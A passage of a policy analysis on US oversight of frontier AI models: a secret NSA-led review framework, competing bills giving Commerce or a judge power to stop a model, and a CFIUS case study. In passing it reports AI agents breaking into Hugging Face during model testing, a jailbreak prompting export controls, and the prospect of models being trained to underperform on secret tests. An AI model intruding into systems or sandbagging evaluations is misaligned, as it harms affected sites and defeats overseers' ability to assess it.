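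Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers, "you know what I mean".

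The order concerns only hacking ability, while the framework covers "national security risks," which could include help with biological weapons. But unlike the order, the framework exempts open-weight models.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the employees to be the developer's own. If so, the review would briefly restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which release rules usually don't cover.

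The review would still come late, because officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A model can do harm before then. OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in an incident that began with tests of an unreleased model. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

No single office would be in charge of the review. Several officials would conduct it, according to Axios's sources, so it is unclear who would have to explain a mistake.

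### Open models and smaller companies

The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies the review might later include open-weight models.

The review leaves out open-weight models partly because many of the best ones come from China. A voluntary American process "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. But the exemption also applies to American companies, so a developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

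Smaller companies worry instead about being left out. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, and they don't know whether they could submit a model themselves.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework prevents companies from sharing models with those governments. That could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models and worked with CAISI.

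### Attempts to see the rules

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government sent it 132 pages, almost completely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

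Intelligence officials gained more control in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is supposed to carry out an accord with six AI developers. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

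The law bars the Director of National Intelligence from any policy role in CFIUS reviews, but on AI the director now both oversees the agencies that gather the intelligence and leads the task force that makes policy.

### Does the NSA know best?

The first argument for NSA leadership is expertise. The NSA's staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can recognize a dangerous hacking tool. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. The agency also knows about secret attacks that civilian testers could not include in their tests.

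"Only" is too strong, given CAISI's published work on hacking, but a test that drew on the NSA's files could catch things CAISI would miss. Hacking is also a sensible place to start because, as Just Security points out, it is easier to test than many other dangers, since a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't.

But a hacking test can miss other dangers. A future model might know as much about biological viruses as Mythos 5 but lack its skill at hacking. It would then fall below the order's threshold, no matter how much it could help someone design a virus. The framework's broader wording might cover such a model, but the NSA's skill with computer networks would be little help in judging it. Section 3 names no role for the Energy Department, which knows about nuclear weapons, or for any health agency.

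The NSA can also make mistakes within its own field. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Many civilian regulators also do both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, writes safety rules and licenses reactors under them, but it publishes most of the rules, and a company can challenge a decision in court. An AI developer cannot easily dispute its score, because both the test and the score are secret.

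### Would a public threshold help attackers?

The second part of the argument is that the NSA should keep its test questions secret. If it published them, foreign hackers could learn which attacks it considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it already uses. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the questions so that it stayed just below the threshold.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide a general description of the threshold. OpenAI publicly describes its "Critical" level of hacking ability without revealing the tests. The NSA could publish a similar description, which would help developers tell months ahead whether a model was likely to need review.

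There is even less reason to hide the framework, which deals mostly with procedures such as where to store a model and how to protect a company's secrets. The order doesn't classify it. A White House official told Axios only that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, and did not identify any harm from publication.

### Is the NSA faster?

Supporters can also argue that new hacking abilities appear too quickly for hearings and public comment. A recent scare over encryption gives this argument some support. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break the encryption protecting the internet. The companies had not broken it but thought they might with enough computing power.

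The administration asked the companies to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The NSA then warned the public to move to newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, and published instructions. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some current encryption, though these posed no immediate threat. A civilian regulator with no codebreakers might have taken much longer to understand the problem.

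The speed of a model review depends more on its deadline than on which agency leads it. Congress could give a civilian agency the same 30 days and let the NSA advise it. The order limits how long the government has access to a model before the developer shares it with partners, but it sets no deadline for officials to give the company their assessment.

### The NSA's own interest in software flaws

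The NSA's expertise comes from work that gives it a stake in the results of its AI reviews. Its director is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems and also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. Joshua Rudd discussed these roles in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee as the nominee for director (2026).

Defenders want software makers to repair flaws that attackers want left open. The same conflict arises over an AI model that can find thousands of flaws. The NSA might prefer to delay the model's public release in order to use the model before its targets could fix their systems. It might also review a company less strictly if it needed that company's model.

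The NSA is already an Anthropic customer. Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that the agency has used a version of Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency in June. It is not known whether the NSA used Mythos in actual attacks.

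The NSA would like to use many more AI models than it does now. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland in August. Access could mean testing a model before release or using it afterward like any other customer. A separate directive from June requires defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

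The NSA asks to see every unreleased model and also wants to use them, and nobody outside the government can check which purpose influenced a particular finding. None of this proves that the NSA has skewed a review to suit its own needs. In the encryption case, it warned people to protect their data even though weak encryption would make its spying easier.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

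The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes in October that would leave the NSA in place. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

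This would help catch technical mistakes, such as a test that underestimates a model's abilities because the testers gave it poor tools. It would do less to counter the influence of the NSA's own interests, because the centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor funded from outside the Defense Department, such as CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory, would be freer to disagree.

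Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A small electric company could then find out whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it thought it met. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the hacking tests. It would also return a substantive task to the Commerce Department, which is only consulted on design under the order.

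### Is the review voluntary?

On paper, a company can ignore the review, since the order sets no penalty for doing so. In August, Defense One noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the program was fully running or that any company had submitted a model.

In practice, companies have good reason to fear refusing. Anthropic did not promise to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and Commerce imposed export controls that evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited release. It may have thought the request was reasonable, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

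Critics as politically different as the Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, therefore call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that companies need permission even though no law requires it. Thierer predicted that this "behind-closed-doors" system would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's AI rules, Nolan reported.

In December, VandeHei went further, reporting that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and comparing the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause their encryption research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports and the NSA's statement could both be true if the request came from another part of the administration. If VandeHei is right about the rejected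 models, though, the review is less voluntary in practice than the order's wording suggests.

A license process would give a company more protection than an informal request does. An applicant to the FCC knows which questions it must answer, sees the unclassified case against it and receives a decision with reasons. A developer that agrees to an informal request may get none of these protections, and it has no refusal to appeal.

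Informal pressure also works unevenly, and is strongest on companies that want government contracts or fear export controls. As Just Security argues, a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer, a company under a foreign adversary's control, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year.

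## Bills that would let Commerce stop an AI model

The NSA-led review is voluntary, so the administration turned to export law when it wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The main AI safety bill in Congress would instead give the commerce secretary a power written specifically for stopping AI models, and would bar other officials from using older laws to do the same. This is exclusive authority, meaning that a statute names one official who may act on a given ground and rules out the use of other laws.

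Congress wrote an earlier exclusivity clause in 1978, when it made two sets of wiretapping laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush had the NSA listen to some calls without the warrants those laws required. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized force against al-Qaeda, and that the Constitution gave him the power anyway. In 2008 Congress added that only a statute that expressly said so could authorize surveillance by other means. An exclusivity clause therefore needs precise wording, and a president may still claim a constitutional power to ignore it.

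### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license independent verifiers, private organizations that check developers' safety work.

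A developer would need a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records, would examine how the company uses its models internally, and would report at least every six months.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

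- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An *imminent* catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". The disaster itself does not have to be near. If a model on sale today could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the risk is arguably already present, so the secretary could act even if nobody is known to be trying to make one. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly and require signs that an attack was near.

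A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral, including against smaller developers that have no verifier.

### From the first order to the courtroom

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The order could stop a company from releasing a model, using it internally or continuing to develop it. The secretary would first have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there were no time for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing.

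| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Four committees of Congress must have a copy |
| 10 | The company's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary must rule, if the company asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

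The secretary cannot repeat a provisional order on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. The secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift it.

At the hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The company does not have to prove its model safe. But the secretary also decides the outcome and may choose the hearing officer.

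A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ever decide whether the evidence supported it. A provisional order that lasted only 18 days, as the Fable 5 dispute did, would end before a court could examine it.

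### Where would the secret evidence come from?

Section 8, which creates the emergency power, requires the secretary to consult only the under secretary for AI security. The secretary appoints that official and can act without the official's agreement. The section gives no role to the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence, or the Defense or Energy departments. As written, this is not a hybrid design, because no security agency has a defined part in the decision.

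The commerce secretary could still get classified evidence informally. The department already handles intelligence in its export work, and the NSA could volunteer what it knows or the president could tell it to help. But no agency would have to search its files or reply by a deadline. The verifiers could not fill this gap, because the bill gives them access to companies' secrets but not the government's, so they might miss a nuclear danger that an NNSA scientist would recognize immediately.

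Using the evidence would be even harder, because at a hearing the secretary must give the company "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill lets the secretary redact parts of a published order and send Congress a classified annex, but it makes no such exception for hearings.

If the secretary relied on messages that the NSA had intercepted, the company would be entitled to see them, so the NSA might withhold them from the secretary. Or the secretary might read them and then claim to have relied only on ordinary test results, which would leave the company unable to respond to the real basis for the decision. A court might infer an exception for classified material, but Congress could avoid the dispute by writing one into the law.

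A bill could require the secretary to give the company an unclassified summary and let lawyers with clearances see the rest. As in CFIUS reviews, it could require a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence, but within days rather than a month. It could also let the Defense and Energy departments comment on an urgent decision but not veto it.

### Would the bill have stopped the June order?

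The exclusivity clause covers any federal action, including the president's, that restricts a frontier model "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for that purpose unless that law expressly referred to section 8. A company could sue to block an action that broke this rule.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter relied on export provisions about emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence services, and did not cite a catastrophic risk. If a court accepted those reasons, the FRONTIER Act would not have barred the letter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes the clause as limiting action on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", which leaves other grounds open.

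Anthropic could have argued that the letter's stated reasons were not the main ones. Officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block it. Foreign customers then regained access along with everyone else, which suggests that officials worried about what the model could do as well as who was using it. With enough such evidence, a judge might have found that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the decision.

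The government would have had a good reply, either that it feared serious hacking but not a billion-dollar disaster, or that its real concern was foreign spies. Oddly, the bill would require a secretary who alleges a catastrophe to provide a hearing and written reasons, while one who alleges a smaller danger could use export law and provide neither, which would give officials an incentive to understate the risk.

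The clause would therefore have barred the use of export law for one reason, but not for others. It would also have made little difference to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request and had no order to challenge.

Congress could close more of the gap by restricting orders based on their effect. For example, it could forbid officials to use export controls in a way that cuts off users inside the United States. Commerce could still block a sale to a Chinese military laboratory, but it could not impose a rule on foreign users that a company could obey only by disconnecting everyone. A company that had failed to verify its users' nationality might exploit this restriction, so the law would need to set a deadline for verification.

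### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion, but requires Commerce to persuade a federal judge before acting against a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision later.

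The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

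That imbalance would be easy to correct in a later draft. The choice to go to court first is harder to judge. Federal judges can rule on urgent requests within a day, and their lifetime appointments give them less reason than a cabinet secretary to please the president. But few judges can evaluate a test of a model's ability to design viruses, and the judge in such a case could not simply trust the government's experts. A judge who needed two weeks to understand the evidence might rule after the developer had published the model's weights.

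The draft's requirements for evaluators would also be weaker. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but they could certify themselves instead of earning a license. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who warns that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

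However, Anthropic's draft may go further than the FRONTIER Act on exclusivity. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If the wording is that broad, the draft would have given Anthropic a stronger argument against Lutnick's letter.

Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch." In June, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft keeps that power but adds protections for the developer. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

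### Testing by the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making the Energy Department the lead agency instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit the models to a testing program in the department and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

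This bill handles classified evidence better than the FRONTIER Act. The program would include classified tests, and the Department of Energy already has cleared scientists, secure computers and the NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Its laboratories also work on biology and hacking, but the department has less experience with them than with nuclear physics. It also has a conflict of interest like the old Atomic Energy Commission's, because its laboratories develop and use AI themselves, including for weapons research.

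Testing would be mandatory, but a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were alarming. The energy secretary would use the program's findings to recommend a permanent system to Congress, so the bill is mainly a way to gather evidence for later regulation.

### Putting CAISI into law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much longer discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The earlier draft would have established CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, in law, moved it out of the standards institute NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. CAISI would have licensed the verifiers and written rules for them.

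*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but opposes passing it as written because it would override too many state laws. The paper also finds the plan's enforcement unclear, because CAISI could fine a company for failing to hire a verifier but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice. None of the main safety provisions the paper describes would let the government stop a model.

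The FRONTIER Act grants that power and overrides fewer state laws, but it leaves out CAISI and gives the center's planned duties to the under secretary. It does not require the under secretary to use CAISI's staff or tests. Section 8 requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published relevant testing methods, and it does not require the secretary to publish any. Congress could combine the two plans by having CAISI publish the methods and test the model before any final order.

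### Who does what under each plan

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence? | Licensed verifiers and Commerce | Self-certified evaluators, Commerce and the judge | The Energy Department, including classified tests | Licensed verifiers and CAISI |
| Who recommends? | Verifiers and the under secretary | Commerce, in its petition | The Energy Department, to Congress | Verifiers, to the developer |
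| Who decides whether to stop a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal judge | Nobody, if the developer cooperates with testing | Nobody in government |
| Who answers for the result? | The commerce secretary, to a court and Congress | Commerce for its case, the judge for the ruling | The energy secretary for the tests, the developer for the release | CAISI for the verifiers, the developer for the release |

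The FRONTIER Act makes it clearest who is responsible, because a secretary who wrongly takes a model offline or ignores a verifier's warning cannot blame a committee. But it concentrates that responsibility in an official who may never see the most important evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the evidence to people better equipped to assess it, but they have no power to act on it.

### Emergency power and political revenge

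One argument for a strong emergency power is speed, because an order can prevent a release only if it arrives before the company publishes the model's weights. After that, an order binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the file. The power would also cover unreleased models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

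Bullock also expects that, without a statute, security agencies will keep handling dangerous models case by case, with legally doubtful powers and no fair process. On this view, even a flawed emergency power is better than another June letter, because it at least gives the company reasons, a hearing and eventually review by a judge. He also argues that the government should start building its expertise before a crisis, since doing so will take years.

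The opposing fear is that a president could use the power to punish a company. Anthropic has already gone to court over its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the administration's AI order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary accountability. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so the secretary may find it hard to refuse if the president wants a critic's model switched off.

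The FRONTIER Act would make it harder, but not impossible, for a secretary to hide revenge against a company. A final order needs published reasons, and the company could ask a judge why a competitor's similar model was still on sale. These protections are weakest in the first 45 days, when a secretary could take a model offline during an important product launch, then drop the matter before any court could review the evidence. The company might not be able to use the exception for constitutional claims, because it would be objecting to the secretary's motive rather than to the law.

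An order can also apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". This would let a hospital keep using a model while the public lost access, but it would also let the secretary choose which customers had the best tools.

A compromise would keep the secretary's power to act immediately but end the order after about ten days unless a judge agreed to extend it. The judge would only have to find credible evidence of a catastrophic risk, not settle every technical dispute. A company would not have to wait 45 days to argue that it was being punished. Ten days is long enough to check whether the secretary has test results, though it may be too short to reproduce a complicated biological test.

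### Where the bills stand

None of these plans is law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since July 23, when the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

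The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, but the Senate has not passed it. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when Bullock assessed it in July. In October, Anthropic promised to rewrite its draft's provisions on state law, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". It also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

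The two introduced bills will expire unless both chambers pass them before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If they expire, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in a later Congress.

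## Vetoes, deadlock and diffused responsibility

The FRONTIER Act would let one secretary stop a model. Most hybrid designs divide such decisions among several agencies, which can go wrong in three ways:

- In a *veto*, one agency blocks a decision that the others support.
- In a *deadlock*, the agencies reach no decision at all.
- With *diffused responsibility*, they do reach one, but outsiders cannot hold any person or agency to it.

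Suppose Commerce, the Energy Department and the NSA had to license AI models together. The NSA could then veto a license even if the other two agencies approved it. If Commerce wanted to approve a model, Energy wanted more tests and neither gave way, the agencies would be deadlocked and the developer would wait without an answer. If all three approved a model and someone used it to attack a water company, Commerce might say it had relied on the NSA's tests, and the NSA might say it had only given advice.

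Abolishing vetoes may speed up decisions, but an agency whose consent is no longer required can more easily deny responsibility for them.

### Who has a veto?

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of vetoes to compare legislatures and party systems. Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart and when each is more united internally. An extra agency that always agrees with an existing one therefore adds no real obstacle.

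On this definition, who has a veto depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under a licensing law, a developer can't release a model without a license, so an agency that withholds its concurrence keeps the model off the market. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a developer release a model unless the commerce secretary stops it. If Congress amended that bill to require the NSA's concurrence in the secretary's order, the NSA could block the order and keep a dangerous model on sale.

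Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that agencies also gain independence when the politicians above them cannot agree on a change. For example, Congress has not passed an AI law, which left the Commerce Department to decide how far its export powers extended.

### Five agencies and one model

Suppose five agencies examine every new model. Each wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time and catches a dangerous one 50% of the time. These rates are hypothetical, chosen to illustrate how much the voting rule matters.

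If each of five agencies independently passes 90% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones, all five will pass 59% of safe models (0.9^5) and 3% of dangerous ones (0.5^5). A rule that lets any one agency block a release therefore stops 41% of safe models and 97% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides alone | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of five can block | 41% | 97% |
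| Two of five must object | 8% | 81% |
| Three of five must object | 1% | 50% |

Requiring three objections almost eliminates false alarms but catches no more dangerous models than one agency would. Requiring a majority catches more than one agency would only if each agency catches over half of them. If each caught 60%, a majority would catch 68%.

Requiring two objections to stop a model catches more dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than relying on a single agency. If 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, replacing the two-objection rule with a single veto catches, on average, 0.8 more dangerous models per 100 but stops about 31 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 40 times as bad as stopping a safe one, which may be true of a model that could help start an epidemic.

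Real agencies rarely judge independently. CFIUS members all read the same threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence, and officials reviewing AI models under Executive Order 14409 would share one set of hacking tests. Suppose that all five agencies follow a shared report half the time, and that the report is wrong as often as a single agency would be. If any one agency can veto a model, the group then catches 73% of dangerous models instead of 97%, and still stops 25% of safe ones. If the agencies always follow the report, all five perform the same as one under any voting rule. Pressure from the president can have the same effect, since every department head answers to him.

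Agencies can become more independent by running different tests, but then majority voting is risky. Suppose five agencies vote on a model that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department would object 90% of the time. The other four know little about nuclear weapons, so each would object only 10% of the time, as it would to a safe model. If three agencies must object to block a model, this one would be blocked only about 5% of the time.

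Energy therefore needs a way to stop such a model without winning a vote. But if every agency had a veto in its own field, and each still raised a false alarm 10% of the time, they would again stop 41% of safe models, so someone has to check whether each objection is sound.

### How Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel announced that it would buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The leaders of the United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, as did Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who were both seeking votes in Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters. On March 14, 2024, before CFIUS had opened its review, Biden said it was "vital" that U.S. Steel remain American-owned.

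CFIUS's main concern was that Nippon Steel might later cut production in the United States, leaving builders, farmers and transportation projects short of steel. Nippon Steel offered binding promises to invest in the mills and maintain their capacity. But in their *Petition for Review* (2025), U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel told a court that CFIUS staff had refused to negotiate. The companies said the staff explained in October that their political superiors had not authorized them even to comment on a draft agreement.

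In a letter of December 14, CFIUS listed four meetings, three phone calls and three revised proposals since early September (Alper, 2024, *Despite revamped proposals, Nippon Steel deal on track to be blocked*). It said its members had not agreed on whether Nippon Steel's promises would work, and argued that the company might spend the money elsewhere if demand for steel fell. Tatiana Sullivan, a former CFIUS official at the Defense Department, replied that this was a general worry about markets and not a specific threat.

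CFIUS had already let the companies restart its review twice. Its members still disagreed when the review period ended on December 23, so the case went to Biden. The companies made another offer on December 30, but the law firm Linklaters noted that the offer was less valuable because it was limited to ten years.

On January 3, 2025, Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of United States Steel and gave the companies 30 days to abandon it (Biden, 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*). He said there was credible evidence of a threat to national security but did not describe it.

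Trump became president that month and changed his mind about the deal. On April 7 he told CFIUS to start its review again and report within 45 days, giving each member's position and reasons, according to the White House's *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*. The members disagreed again, but a White House official said most of them thought conditions could probably address any risks, according to a Reuters story carried by Air Freight News.

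On June 13 Trump allowed the purchase on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. In his order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he affirmed Biden's finding of a threat but concluded that the agreement could adequately reduce it. No president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

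The agreement includes a "golden share", a special class of stock that lets the government appoint a director and block certain decisions. U.S. Steel needs government consent to close or idle plants, move jobs or production abroad, or reduce its promised investment of $11 billion through 2028. *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel* (Levy, 2025) lists these and several other restrictions.

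U.S. Steel's charter gives the power of consent to Trump by name, or to someone he chooses, while he is president. The Treasury and Commerce departments will hold it under any other president, according to the Associated Press' *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout* (2025).

In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company dropped the plan, and the White House said it had threatened to use the golden share, Transport Topics (2025) reported. In November Trump gave the share's powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce.

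The government's rights also complicated the company's talks with its union the next year. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reported that U.S. Steel might be more reluctant to promise higher wages because it could no longer freely change its investments if business worsened.

### Which failure does the case show?

CFIUS deadlocked, but the government as a whole did not. The law sent the dispute to the president, who decided it in 11 days.

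A minority of CFIUS members may also have blocked approval. The companies understood that the Defense, State and Treasury departments accepted their promises, and that opposition led by the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, prevented a consensus. The companies had an interest in saying so, but David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's CFIUS office, also concluded from press reports that most members wanted to clear the deal, according to S&P Global. If so, the objectors could stop CFIUS from approving the purchase, though only Biden could prohibit it.

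Responsibility was diffused within CFIUS, but voters knew which president to praise or blame for each decision because Biden signed the ban and Trump signed the approval. The public knows CFIUS members' positions only through leaks and the companies' account. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) confirms that the details of both reviews, and the agreement itself, remain secret.

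Most CFIUS members apparently thought in both reviews that conditions could make Nippon Steel's purchase safe, yet one president blocked it and the next allowed it. By 2025 the company had promised much more investment, so the two proposals were not identical. Even so, escalating the case broke the deadlock by giving the decision to presidents who had taken public positions before reading the committee's advice.

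### Do security objections get extra deference?

Officials may accept a weak objection because it concerns national security. The rules for CFIUS and the Entity List encourage this by letting one department hold out against the others.

But officials do not always defer. By Mi-Yong Kim's account, the chair of the export Operating Committee has overruled the Pentagon in some cases.

In the U.S. Steel case, the trade office reportedly objected most strongly, while the Pentagon thought conditions would be enough. The law firm Freshfields advised companies to expect concerns from agencies that do not usually handle security. An economic worry may therefore have more influence when an agency presents it as a security risk, even if the security agencies do not share it.

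An AI law could limit vetoes by specifying which agency may object to what. The NSA could object to a model's ability to hack, and the Energy Department to its ability to provide information about nuclear weapons. The trade office could still give its views, but it could not block a model by describing foreign competition as a security threat.

### A lead agency and a deadline

Naming a lead agency is not enough to prevent deadlock. The Treasury chaired the U.S. Steel review, with Commerce as co-lead, but neither could overrule the objectors. A lead agency can settle a dispute only if it has the power to decide after hearing the others, as the Operating Committee's chair does for most export licenses. When one agency has that power, the public also knows which agency to hold responsible.

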